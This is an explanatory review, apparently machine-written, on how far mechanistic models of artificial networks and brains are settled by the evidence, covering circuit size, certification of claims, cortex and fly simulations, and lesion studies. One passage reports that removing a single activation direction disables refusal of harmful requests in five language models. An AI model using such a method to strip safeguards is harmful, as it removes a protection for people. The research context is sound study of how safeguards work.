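| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

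These subsets are probably not rival mechanisms, although a researcher who had found only one might have called it the mechanism. The effect of each subset was close to a scaled-down sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any four neurons then flip the answer, so many subsets work, including some that share no neurons, but each is part of the same sum. If the lead is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share some.

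This would also explain why such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. The separate subsets also passed only a logit-based test, which did not check the text the model would write. Part of the effect is also general disruption, as the earlier resampling result shows.

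### Equal accuracy with circuits of different sizes

The number of components that carry an answer can vary even between networks that behave alike. *Same behavior, different mechanism* defines circuit size as the smallest number of components a researcher can swap to change the answer as intended more than 90% of the time. It reports this size for 30 small networks trained to classify whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen of three and one of four.

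For indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture but different training seeds needed two each. All six models were about 99% accurate. These counts include only the heads that carry the answer at the last token, so they are much smaller than the 26 heads in the published circuit.

The study also found that in each of the five two-head models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold. A narrow enough question can therefore have a single answer, even though broader questions about the circuit do not.

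Circuit size depends on the success threshold. With a 90% threshold, the size is two if the best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time, but at least three if it succeeds 89.9% of the time. In one model, the size under a 95% threshold went from two to three and back late in training, while task accuracy stayed between 97 and 99%. Because a tiny change in the network can change the size by a whole head, researchers should report the success rates alongside the size.

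### What an experiment can certify

The same paper offers a general theory of which claims about a mechanism an experiment can settle. To certify a claim is to assert it using a procedure that asserts a false claim at most 5% of the time. Imagine all the networks for which the claim would be false, and take the one that the experiment finds hardest to tell from the real network. If both give the same results in every test the experiment allows, no number of tests can certify the claim. Otherwise the average number of tests is at least

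ln(1/0.05) / *D* ≈ 3.0 / *D*

where *D* is the average evidence per test that separates the two networks, measured as a KL divergence. The closer the nearest rival, the smaller *D* is and the more tests the claim needs. The table applies the formula to the claim that swapping a given set of heads works more than 90% of the time. The nearest rival is then a network in which it works exactly 90% of the time.

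| True success rate | *D* | Least average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,230 |

Halving the gap from two percentage points to one roughly quadruples the resources required. In the paper's tests on language models and small recurrent networks, the resources used followed this pattern but were 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

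When *D* is zero, the researcher needs a different experiment. The paper constructs two four-unit systems, one with feedback loops and one that is a simple chain. At the moment of measurement, their outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, so input-output tests done then cannot tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives 20-to-1 odds in favor of the right system after about 17 trials.

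The number of interventions needed also depends on what is being claimed. Showing that some set of at most three heads is enough requires finding only one such set, while showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. In the language models the researchers audited, testing all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

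#### The audit of 223 claims

The researchers tried this on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: IOI, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before running the audit on new prompts, they registered claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" and the number of tests they expected to need. They could stop as soon as the evidence was sufficient, as with the confidence sequences described earlier.

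They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within a range meant to cover 80%. Every certified set of heads also passed its threshold on another sample of prompts.

The success rate is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers registered only claims that the pilot had suggested were true and audited only those they had the resources to check. The result shows that the procedure works and that the resources it needs are predictable, but it doesn't show that 99% of published circuit claims would pass. The certified claims are also modest. For example, "At most three heads are enough" leaves open whether other sets of three would work equally well and what any of the heads compute.

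In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the researchers also ruled out every smaller set, so the exact circuit size is known. Recalling capitals took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but exactly three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

### Choosing between models and reporting the rest

Some researchers would say it is harmless for several models to fit the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

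An experiment in *Same behavior, different mechanism* supports this view when the goal is control. In five language models, the researchers certified that removing at least one direction from the activations makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Removing the direction they chose cut refusals from between 65 and 91% of these requests to at most 1.4%. Someone who wants to know whether the safeguard is easy to disable doesn't need to know whether removing other directions would also have worked.

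However, the pragmatic view is safe only for inputs and interventions on which the surviving models agree. The counting and nesting rules for brackets gave the same answers on all the training strings but opposite answers on some new ones. Control can also fail if a researcher disables one of two redundant routes and the network keeps using the other. Anyone who relies on one surviving model should therefore check whether the others imply the same result for the intended use.

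If the models make different predictions, the disagreement suggests the next test. Suppose the network containing the XOR neuron from the first table computes "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)". In one model, the neuron carries "*a* or *b*", and in another it carries "*a* and *b*". The researcher can run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, where the answer is 0, and replace the neuron's activation with its value for 0 and 1. Under the "or" model, the neuron's value is 1 in both cases, so the answer should stay 0. Under the "and" model, the value drops from 1 to 0, so the answer should become 1. Most other swaps would be less useful. For instance, exchanging activations between the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 changes nothing under either model.

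Some rival models will usually still fit the evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most runs select. The researcher should test this shared core separately, scoring it by edge and on every type of input. The report should also include the alternative circuits, how much they overlap, and how accurate each one is on the inputs used to find the others. For a group of neurons, reporting each neuron's separate effect and the smallest subsets that work helps readers tell a sum of small contributions from a real alternative.

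The final claim should include only what the surviving models share. For the copying task, a list of connections from one search would be too detailed, since most of them change when someone repeats the search. The study supports a more general description, in which previous token heads and induction heads do the copying. Between 85 and 100% of this pathway appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. The claim can name the heads that recur in a particular model, but it should leave open which of the remaining connections the model needs.

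## How mechanistic models of brains are built and tested

Researchers who study artificial networks combine evidence by checking one claim in several ways. Neuroscientists integrate data in an older and more literal sense, by putting measurements of cells, synapses, wiring and activity into a single simulation of part of a brain. Many different simulations can fit the same measurements, so the problem from the last section remains.

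Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike if the sending neuron is excitatory, and less likely if it is inhibitory. A mechanistic model of a brain circuit simulates these effects for many neurons at once.

### Where the data come from

| Data | How researchers get them | What they determine in the model |
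|---|---|---|
| Cell types and shapes | Tracing neurons under a microscope | How many neurons of each type there are, and how far their branches reach |
| Electrical recordings | Injecting current into single neurons | When a neuron spikes |
| Synapse measurements | Making one neuron spike while recording from another | How strong and how long the effect is |
| Wiring | Electron-microscope images of very thin slices | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses |
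| Activity | Electrodes or imaging in a living animal | What the finished simulation should reproduce |

One animal can rarely provide all the data a mechanistic model needs. Electron microscopy requires slicing up dead tissue, most synapse measurements come from brain slices kept alive in a dish, and recording natural activity requires a whole animal. Researchers therefore combine data from different animals and laboratories and fill the gaps with assumptions.

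Some models are built from limited data. Romani, Antonietti and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*, modelled a region called CA1 with about 456,000 neurons, but started from the shapes of only 43. They scaled and cloned these to make 2,592 variants. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, modelled the touch-sensing cortex of two-week-old rats. Where they had no suitable data, they used measurements from mice or adult rats, or used data from two subregions to represent the whole area.

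Model builders usually check each part against experiments, but some of these checks can hardly fail. Romani and colleagues' algorithm proposes synapses wherever two neurons come close enough, then removes some to match the measured density of synapses along the axons (the neurons' output fibres). The model matched that density well (a correlation of 0.91), but this mainly confirms that the algorithm worked. The total number of synapses that each type of neuron forms was a harder test, and the correlation was only 0.52 and not statistically significant, perhaps because the experiments had small samples and slicing the tissue cuts axons short.

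### A simulated piece of mouse visual cortex

Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) simulated a cylinder of mouse primary visual cortex in the preprint *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, which lets readers follow each dataset from construction to testing. They built ten versions, each with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections.

An electron-microscope dataset called V1DD provided the probability that two types of neuron connect at a given distance. Another, MICrONS, provided the number of input synapses per neuron. Synapse strengths came from recordings of pairs of neurons, and 201 simple electrical models, each fitted to a real mouse neuron, determined when the simulated neurons spike. Near-projecting neurons, a type found in layer 5 of the cortex's six layers, had no synapse recordings, so the modelers used values from layer 6.

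#### Training on moving stripes

The newly built network was stable but fired too little, so Ito and colleagues trained it to match recordings of 3,156 neurons from 48 mice. Each of the 1,875 training steps simulated half a second of grey screen and half a second of drifting gratings (moving stripes) at 80% contrast. Training could change the strength of connections within the cortex and of background input from elsewhere, but it could not add connections or turn an excitatory one into an inhibitory one. A penalty also kept the connection strengths for each pair of cell types close to their measured distribution.

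Training a network of spiking neurons is difficult because a neuron either spikes or doesn't. A tiny change to a synapse usually has no effect, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the synapse. When calculating the adjustments, the team replaced the abrupt step between not spiking and spiking with a gradual slope, but kept all-or-nothing spikes in the simulation.

The training targets were firing rates, synchrony and selectivity, which is how strongly a neuron prefers some stripes to others. Suppose a neuron fires 8 times a second when vertical stripes move left or right, and twice a second when horizontal stripes move up or down. With only these four directions, its orientation selectivity is

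(8 + 8 − 2 − 2) / (8 + 8 + 2 + 2) = 0.6

Its direction selectivity is zero, because it responds equally to opposite directions.

#### Testing on new images

Ito and colleagues compared the network with real neurons using a similarity score equal to 1 minus the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of real neurons but 40% of simulated ones fire less than twice a second, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap, the score is 0.70. The table shows median scores across cell types.

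| Measure | Before training | After training | Role of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, grey screen | 0.21 | 0.80 | Fitted |
| Firing rate, gratings | 0.21 | 0.70 | Fitted |
| Orientation selectivity, gratings | 0.56 | 0.64 | Fitted |
| Firing rate, natural scenes | 0.24 | 0.65 | Held out |
| Selectivity for particular images, natural scenes | 0.32 | 0.58 | Held out |

The network did nearly as well on 118 natural scenes as on gratings, which is good evidence that training did more than fit responses to stripes. But Ito and colleagues doubled the contrast of the natural images because the simulated input to the cortex was otherwise too weak, and the recordings came from the same survey as the training data. The score also compares whole populations, so it doesn't show whether any simulated neuron responds to a particular picture as a real neuron would.

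The team also tested the model on gratings at contrasts from 5 to 60%. As in mice, two types of inhibitory neuron in the upper layers, called SST and VIP after molecules they produce, responded differently to changes in contrast, although the training targets did not require this.

Another test concerned a difference between cell types that the network could not have learned from its training data. The recordings did not distinguish the three types of excitatory neuron in layer 5, so all three had the same training targets. After training, the near-projecting neurons responded less consistently to repeated images than the other two types. Ito and colleagues then found the same difference in activity recorded from the MICrONS mouse. The difference is probably due to the wiring, since near-projecting neurons receive far fewer synapses.

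#### Construction, fitting and held-out data

The same dataset can appear at more than one stage, so it helps to list what each stage used.

| Stage | Data in the visual-cortex model |
|---|---|
| Construction | Recordings from single neurons and pairs; connection probabilities from V1DD; synapse counts from MICrONS |
| Fitting | Activity during grey screens and high-contrast gratings; measured distributions of synapse strength |
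| Held out | Activity at other contrasts and during natural scenes; consistency of layer 5 responses in MICrONS; relation between synapse size and preferred direction in V1DD |

V1DD was used both to build the model and to test it. After training, the model's excitatory neurons tended to have stronger connections if they preferred similar directions of motion. V1DD, where synapse size served as a measure of strength, showed the same tendency for excitatory neurons as a whole and for two specific pathways. This is a real test because construction used only the probability of a connection and drew its strength at random. A separate dataset would be more convincing, since any peculiarity of the V1DD tissue could affect both the model and the test. For most other pathways, V1DD has too few connections to show whether the tendency holds.

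#### Removing a biological constraint

Ito and colleagues also trained ten networks without the measured distributions of synapse strength. Every excitatory connection started at one value and every inhibitory connection at another, and training did not penalize departures from the measurements. These networks matched the recordings about as well as the original networks did, scoring 0.73 for firing rate and 0.68 for orientation selectivity, compared with 0.70 and 0.64 for the originals.

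But their wiring rules were different. In the original networks, excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 connected more strongly to neurons in those layers that preferred the same direction. Without the constraint, connections were weaker between neurons that preferred similar orientations. The activity data are therefore not enough to determine the synaptic organisation, and a researcher who had trained only one kind of network could have mistaken its wiring rules for a discovery about the cortex.

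Ito and colleagues conclude that biological constraints steer training towards more realistic mechanisms. That is plausible, but they compared only the constrained networks with V1DD. Testing constrained and unconstrained networks against the same synapses would show whether the constraints make the wiring more accurate or only different. They also changed the starting strengths and the penalty together, so their experiment can't show which of the two matters.

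### A neocortex model with few adjustable numbers

Isbister and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their model has 4.2 million neurons with detailed branching shapes and 13.2 billion synapses. Once they had set a value from measurements at one level, they did not change it to improve results at a higher level. For example, they kept the strength of a synapse fitted to recordings from pairs of neurons even when the whole network behaved unrealistically.

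This left ten free parameters. Nine set the strength of input from the rest of the brain to different groups of neurons, and the tenth sets how noisy that input is. Without this input the network was silent, because most of the synapses its neurons normally receive come from outside the model. The input each group needed correlated strongly with a separate estimate of its missing synapses, which is reassuring because the fitting did not use that estimate.

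Ten parameters leave much less room for overfitting than 24 million connection strengths, but Isbister and colleagues also made other choices. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons and so overestimate average firing rates by an unknown amount. The team therefore tried target rates between 10 and 100% of the recorded rates, along with different calcium levels, noise levels and stimulus strengths. Of the 72 combinations, 21 produced realistic timing in response to a whisker touch. The team chose settings for its later experiments from these 21, including a target of 30%.

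They recreated five laboratory experiments in total, but used two of them, both on whisker responses, for calibration. Only the other three can count as tests:

- **Silencing layer 4.** In mice, silencing excitatory neurons in layer 4 weakens the response of layers 2 and 3 to whisker movement. The model reproduced this.
- **Contrast tuning.** The model reproduced most effects of stimulating one type of inhibitory neuron, called PV, on how neurons respond to contrast. But it had no SST neurons with reliable contrast tuning, unlike the original experiment. That experiment was on visual cortex, so a mismatch is hard to interpret.
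- **Reading out a signal.** In brain slices, stimulating ten excitatory neurons was enough for inhibitory neurons to carry a detectable signal. In the model ten had little effect, while 1,000 gave a clear one. Isbister and colleagues had expected a difference because they simulated a living brain instead of a slice, so this result is more a prediction than a test.

#### Where the model and the animal disagree

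Isbister and colleagues report discrepancies between their model and real brains throughout their results. In the model, one pathway from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, seems too strong in layer 6, and another seems too weak in layer 5. Inhibitory neurons in layer 4 respond too late to a whisker touch. In living animals, short bursts of spontaneous activity occur in layers 5 and 6, but in the full model they occur only in layer 6.

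The most important problem appeared when the team moved from seven neighbouring columns of cortex, on which they had calibrated the external input, to the full model. With the same settings and the 30% target from their experiments, the full model produced network-wide bursts of activity. It was stable at targets of 25% and below. They interpret this as a prediction that this area of cortex can't sustain higher rates. A simpler explanation is that each neuron in the full model has 45% more synapses on average, while the external input stayed the same.

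The team also rewired the inhibitory neurons to match patterns from the MICrONS data. After they adjusted the external input again, the new network reached the same target firing rates as the old one, so average firing rates can't show which wiring is right. Responses to a stimulus are more informative, since the rewiring made them stronger in layers 2 and 3 and slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6.

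### What wiring leaves open

Even a complete connectome would not be enough to determine how a circuit behaves. A connectome doesn't directly show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong it is, according to the review *Connectomes*. Researchers infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory from the chemical the neuron probably releases, and its strength from the number of synapses. Mistakes in either inference carry over into the simulation. A connectome also leaves out the electrical properties of the neurons. It can still be very useful. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used one to build the model that the next section covers.

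A single neuron that excites itself shows how much can depend on the information missing from a connectome. Suppose the connectome gives the connection's strength as 0.5 but doesn't give the neuron's gain, which is how strongly it responds to its input. In each time step, the neuron's activity is 0.5 times the gain times its activity in the previous step.

| Gain | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
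|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same wiring, the neuron retains information about its input only briefly at a gain of 1 but indefinitely at a gain of 2.

A recording can distinguish between them, even if it comes from another neuron. Suppose a second neuron receives input only from the first, and its activity is proportional to that input. If the second neuron's activity falls from 0.60 to 0.48 in one step, the ratio is 0.8, so the first neuron must have a gain of 1.6. This works even if the second neuron's gain is unknown, because it cancels out of the ratio. A third neuron that receives no input from the first would provide no information about it, however long the recording.

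In theoretical work on larger networks, summarised in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Ito and colleagues' training data are a weaker constraint because the recordings and the wiring came from different mice. Such recordings can constrain a type of neuron but not the gain of a particular one. MICrONS is valuable partly because it contains both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons.

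Recordings can be ambiguous too. In *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data*, Ladenbauer, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) point out that detailed neuron models can produce the same spikes with different combinations of parameters. They used simpler models and tested their fitting method on recordings with known answers, much as researchers do with planted mechanisms. Experimenters had injected fluctuating currents into 13 neurons, and the method estimated the average and variability of each current from the spike times alone. The estimates correlated strongly with the true values, but were less accurate for excitatory neurons, partly because the basic model left out these neurons' tendency to fire less and less under a steady input.

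### When lesions mislead

Interventions should help choose between models that fit the same recordings, but their results depend on how long the intervention lasts. For example, suddenly silencing a song region in the zebra finches mentioned earlier disrupted their singing, but the birds soon recovered from permanent damage to it.

If the cause is the disturbance downstream, those regions may need a steady supply of spikes, even ones that carry no instructions for the song, and take time to adjust without it. (Zeroing a nearly constant neuron in a language model can mislead in a similar way.) Or the region may normally help produce the song, and the rest of the brain learns to do without it. Recovery alone fits both explanations, so researchers could check whether the birds recover without practising, which would make relearning less likely, and whether the downstream regions return to their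 old pattern of activity or develop a new one.

To simulate lesions, Ito and colleagues silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in the centre of their network. When they silenced the third with the strongest outgoing connections, about 1% of the network's neurons, firing rose widely and the remaining neurons became less selective. When they silenced the third with the weakest connections, excitatory neurons in layers 2 to 4 fired less, although removing inhibition would normally make them fire more. The drop probably occurred because the weakly connected neurons mostly inhibit other inhibitory neurons. Synapses in this model can't change after training, so the results predict the effects of sudden silencing in mice, but not the effects of permanent damage weeks later.

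A simulation can also separate effects that an experiment in an animal combines. Silencing layer 4 removes its influence on the whole circuit, not only on layers 2 and 3. Isbister and colleagues therefore cut only the model's connections from layer 4 to the excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3, and left layer 4 active. The response weakened by almost the same amount, so most of the effect in the model comes from these direct connections. Whether this is also true in a rat depends on how accurate the model's wiring is, and nobody can yet cut those connections alone in a living animal to check.

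## What changes when the network was engineered rather than evolved

With a few lines of code, researchers can cut one set of connections in an artificial network without changing anything else. This access removes many of the obstacles that neuroscientists face, but it doesn't show what the parts are for. Whether anyone ever knew that depends on how the network was made.

### Designed, trained and evolved systems

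Engineers choose a purpose for each transistor in a microprocessor and record it in the plans. The parts of a network that Tracr compiles from a program also have purposes that were chosen and recorded.

People design a neural network's architecture and training process, but not its weights. Nobody decided that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small should copy names. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. The comparison is useful, but a trained network, unlike an ordinary compiled program, never had source code.

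Nobody designed any part of a brain. Natural selection shaped the genes that guide its growth, and the animal's experience changed it further.

Trained networks therefore resemble microprocessors in how easily researchers can examine them, and brains in how their parts came to do what they do.

| | Microprocessor or compiled network | Trained network | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete recording | Yes, in a simulation | Yes, on any number of inputs | No, only some neurons, with noise |
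| Exact repetition | Yes | Yes, apart from tiny numerical differences | No, because the brain keeps changing |
| Free intervention | Any part | Any activation or weight | Some neurons, often with side effects |
| Objective | Stated in the specification | Known to the developers | A matter of inference |
| Training data | None | Known if the developers kept the records | Mostly lost |
| Saved history | Earlier designs | Copies of the network from during training | Fossils and related species |
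| Design document | For every part | For the architecture only | None |

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists many of the advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons because the network reuses each neuron's weights at every position in the image, so a researcher can study all of them. Different laboratories can also study the same neuron, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in an animal usually loses access to it before long, and nobody else can record from it.

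Olah also values feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the image until a neuron responds strongly. If the result is a whole dog's head, the neuron probably detects more than an ear. The method is good for generating ideas, but Hu and colleagues warn that the images can have little to do with the computation they are meant to explain.

### Using the training history

Researchers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, throughout training, but many studies examine only the last one. In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra (2023) argues that this is like explaining an animal's anatomy without considering evolution. A structure in the finished network may look meaningful for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network does now. The table gives her examples from biology and what each could correspond to in a network.

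| In biology | Possible counterpart in a network |
|---|---|
| The human tailbone has lost its original function | A feature from early in training remains but no longer affects the output |
| Complex eyes could develop only after simple light sensing | One mechanism can form only after another |
| An animal with a strong sense of smell relies less on sight | A network that relies on one clue learns less about another |
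| Much of our DNA has no effect on our traits | A feature is a by-product of training and never had a use |

The little-used sixth frequency in the modulo-113 network's embedding may be an example. It could be left over from an earlier solution, or it could never have had a use. Researchers can't tell which from the finished weights, but they might be able to from training checkpoints, by testing whether the output ever depended on that frequency.

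Saphra's team trained text classifiers from different seeds and found clusters of networks that generalised differently. The team examined several checkpoints to see whether the networks in the worse cluster were just slower and would eventually join the better one. Networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster. So the clusters were not just early and late stages of the same process.

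Saphra accepts that training isn't literally evolution, and that watching it can't establish causes without interventions. Some claims, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property, don't depend on the network's history. But researchers can rerun a network's training with one thing changed, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed weight decay. Biologists can run similar experiments on the evolution of bacteria, but rarely on that of animals.

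### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Complete access to a system may not reveal how it works, even if the system was designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so the simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used the first few seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing, as the chip's "behaviours".

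Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example by adding two stored numbers) and saves the result. The addition is done by circuits called adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200, and only one game in 186. In the remaining 45% of cases, it made no difference.

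The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the games that subtracts two numbers before it draws its first picture. A transistor that the chip needs for subtraction would then seem specific to Donkey Kong, although any other game would also stop as soon as it had to subtract.

The other methods also found real patterns without explaining the chip:

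| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel | A few strong relationships | None of the five transistors shown directly controls brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
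| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity | Some correct links between regions | It missed an influence in Pitfall and suggested a false one in Donkey Kong |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real but say little about how the chip processes information |

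The wiring and recordings were complete, and the simulation had no noise, so more data of the same kind would hardly have helped. This is a serious warning against treating a list of which components matter, or what they respond to, as a mechanistic model.

The study provides much less evidence about experiments that test a specific hypothesis, because it didn't include any. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of transistors is an adder. She could set its inputs to 5 and 3 and check that the output is 8, then change the 3 to a 6 and check for 11. Disabling the group would be a much poorer test, since disabling its power supply would have the same effect on the game. Jonas and Kording agree that it would have helped to know to look for adders and to control which instructions the chip carried out during each lesion.

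Their argument had predecessors. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) discusses the older question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. If removing the same transistor from each of a hundred radios reliably caused a buzz, that would show that the transistor is necessary for normal sound, but not how a radio works.

Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* replies that engineers can describe a chip as a hierarchy of modules, while nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised that way. Jonas and Kording also caution against generalising from chips to brains, but they point out that many of the differences, such as the chip's far fewer parts and lack of randomness, should make it easier to analyse. It would be surprising if methods that fail on the chip worked much better on a brain.

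The objection about modules applies to trained networks too. An ordinary training objective rewards the right output and doesn't require each function to have its own part. A researcher may find an adder in a language model, but no design plan guarantees that one exists.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

Evolution has a similar effect, since an animal's survival depends more on what its circuits do than on the exact properties of each neuron. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how much these properties can vary while the circuit's activity stays similar. They simulated a circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts that drives part of a lobster's stomach.

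The simulation had three model neurons, which stand for the main groups in the real circuit, and seven synapses. There were five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. Four synapses could each have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six, which gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. The team simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

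| Requirement | Circuits that meet it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons burst regularly and in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Fifteen features of the rhythm are also in the normal range for 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that met both requirements included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. The seventh, between the second and third neurons, was almost always weak. It is also weak in real animals, so the rhythm does provide some information about the circuit.

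More precise measurements of the rhythm didn't narrow the possibilities much. For each of three circuits, Prinz and colleagues found between 207 and 633 others that differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 features. Most of the synapses in these similar circuits still varied over the full range.

The values still have to combine in the right way, so averaging them can be misleading. In an invented example, a rhythm requires the strengths of two synapses to have a product of 100. One animal has strengths of 2 and 50, and another has 50 and 2. The average strengths are 26 and 26, whose product is 676, so a circuit with the average strengths would not produce the rhythm. Brain models that combine measurements from many animals could have this problem, and so could a mechanistic model that averages over networks from different training seeds.

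The simulations show what is possible in a simplified circuit, not how much real lobsters differ. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is an adequate way to find out. Prinz and colleagues note that a real circuit also has to work when the body releases chemicals that alter its neurons and synapses, which might rule out many of the 452,516 candidate circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports later simulations of 100 circuits with similar outputs, in which the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons themselves. Testing circuits under new conditions therefore narrows the candidates better than measuring the same rhythm more precisely.

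### Evolved wiring with trained parameters

Lappalainen and colleagues built a model that falls between a trained network and a brain. It simulates the motion-detecting part of a fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring comes from electron-microscope studies of flies, and training set most of the properties that the wiring doesn't specify.

The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a factor shared by all connections between the same two types. Training had to set 604 of these factors, plus a response speed and a resting voltage for each of 65 types (the model splits one of the 64 in two), for a total of 734 numbers. It would have had to set more than a million if the wiring were unknown.

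The researchers trained the model to estimate how each part of the image moves in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small additional network, the decoder, converts the neurons' activity into this estimate. It receives the activity at only one moment at a time, so it can't detect motion by itself. This restriction is sensible because a more powerful decoder could have detected the motion itself, and the researchers wanted to attribute that ability to the fly's neurons.

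The team built the model without using recordings of neural activity, so all existing recordings could serve as tests. They trained 50 versions and compared their predictions with results from 26 studies. The median prediction of whether a cell type responds more to brightening or to darkening was correct for all 32 types for which experiments had established the answer. The versions also correctly predicted that cell types T4 and T5 respond selectively to the direction of motion, while their main input cells do not.

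The model needs both the fly's detailed wiring and training on the task to explain how the fly detects motion. Networks with the fly's wiring but random parameters also predicted the responses to brightening and darkening accurately, so the trained model's success on these responses is evidence for the wiring and not for the training. But the random networks predicted direction selectivity poorly. Trained networks that included only which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

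### Fifty versions of the fly model

*FlyHack* (October 2026) examines which mechanistic claims the 50 versions can support. Its author, Aashish Dhawan, also trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same task, in three sizes with five seeds each. The smallest had 8,161 parameters, the same number as the fly model and its decoder.

#### Two illusions

When a moving pattern swaps light and dark at every step, flies react as though it were moving backwards. Between 1 and 46 out of 50 versions of the fly model showed the same illusion, depending on the speed and spacing of the pattern. Some convolutional networks showed it too, including all ten small and medium ones in one condition. Showing the illusion is therefore not good evidence that a model works like a fly.

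Flies also turn when they see a stationary sawtooth pattern, in which the brightness changes gradually and then jumps back. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions would signal motion in the direction that flies turn, and that the direction would reverse when the pattern was reversed. The response also had to be at least 10% as strong as the response to a moving pattern. Only three versions met these conditions for each orientation, and none did for both. No convolutional network succeeded either.

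One possible reason is that training on real motion suppresses responses to still images, but Dhawan did not test this. The simulation also left out eye movements and used approximate brightness values. But the median response was under 3% of the response to a moving pattern, so minor corrections to the stimulus would probably not make the prediction correct.

#### Cutting every connection

In ten versions of the network, Dhawan cut each of the 604 connection classes in turn, where a class contains all connections from one cell type to another. This gives a complete list of the effects of cutting each class alone, which researchers can use to check faster methods without planting a mechanism.

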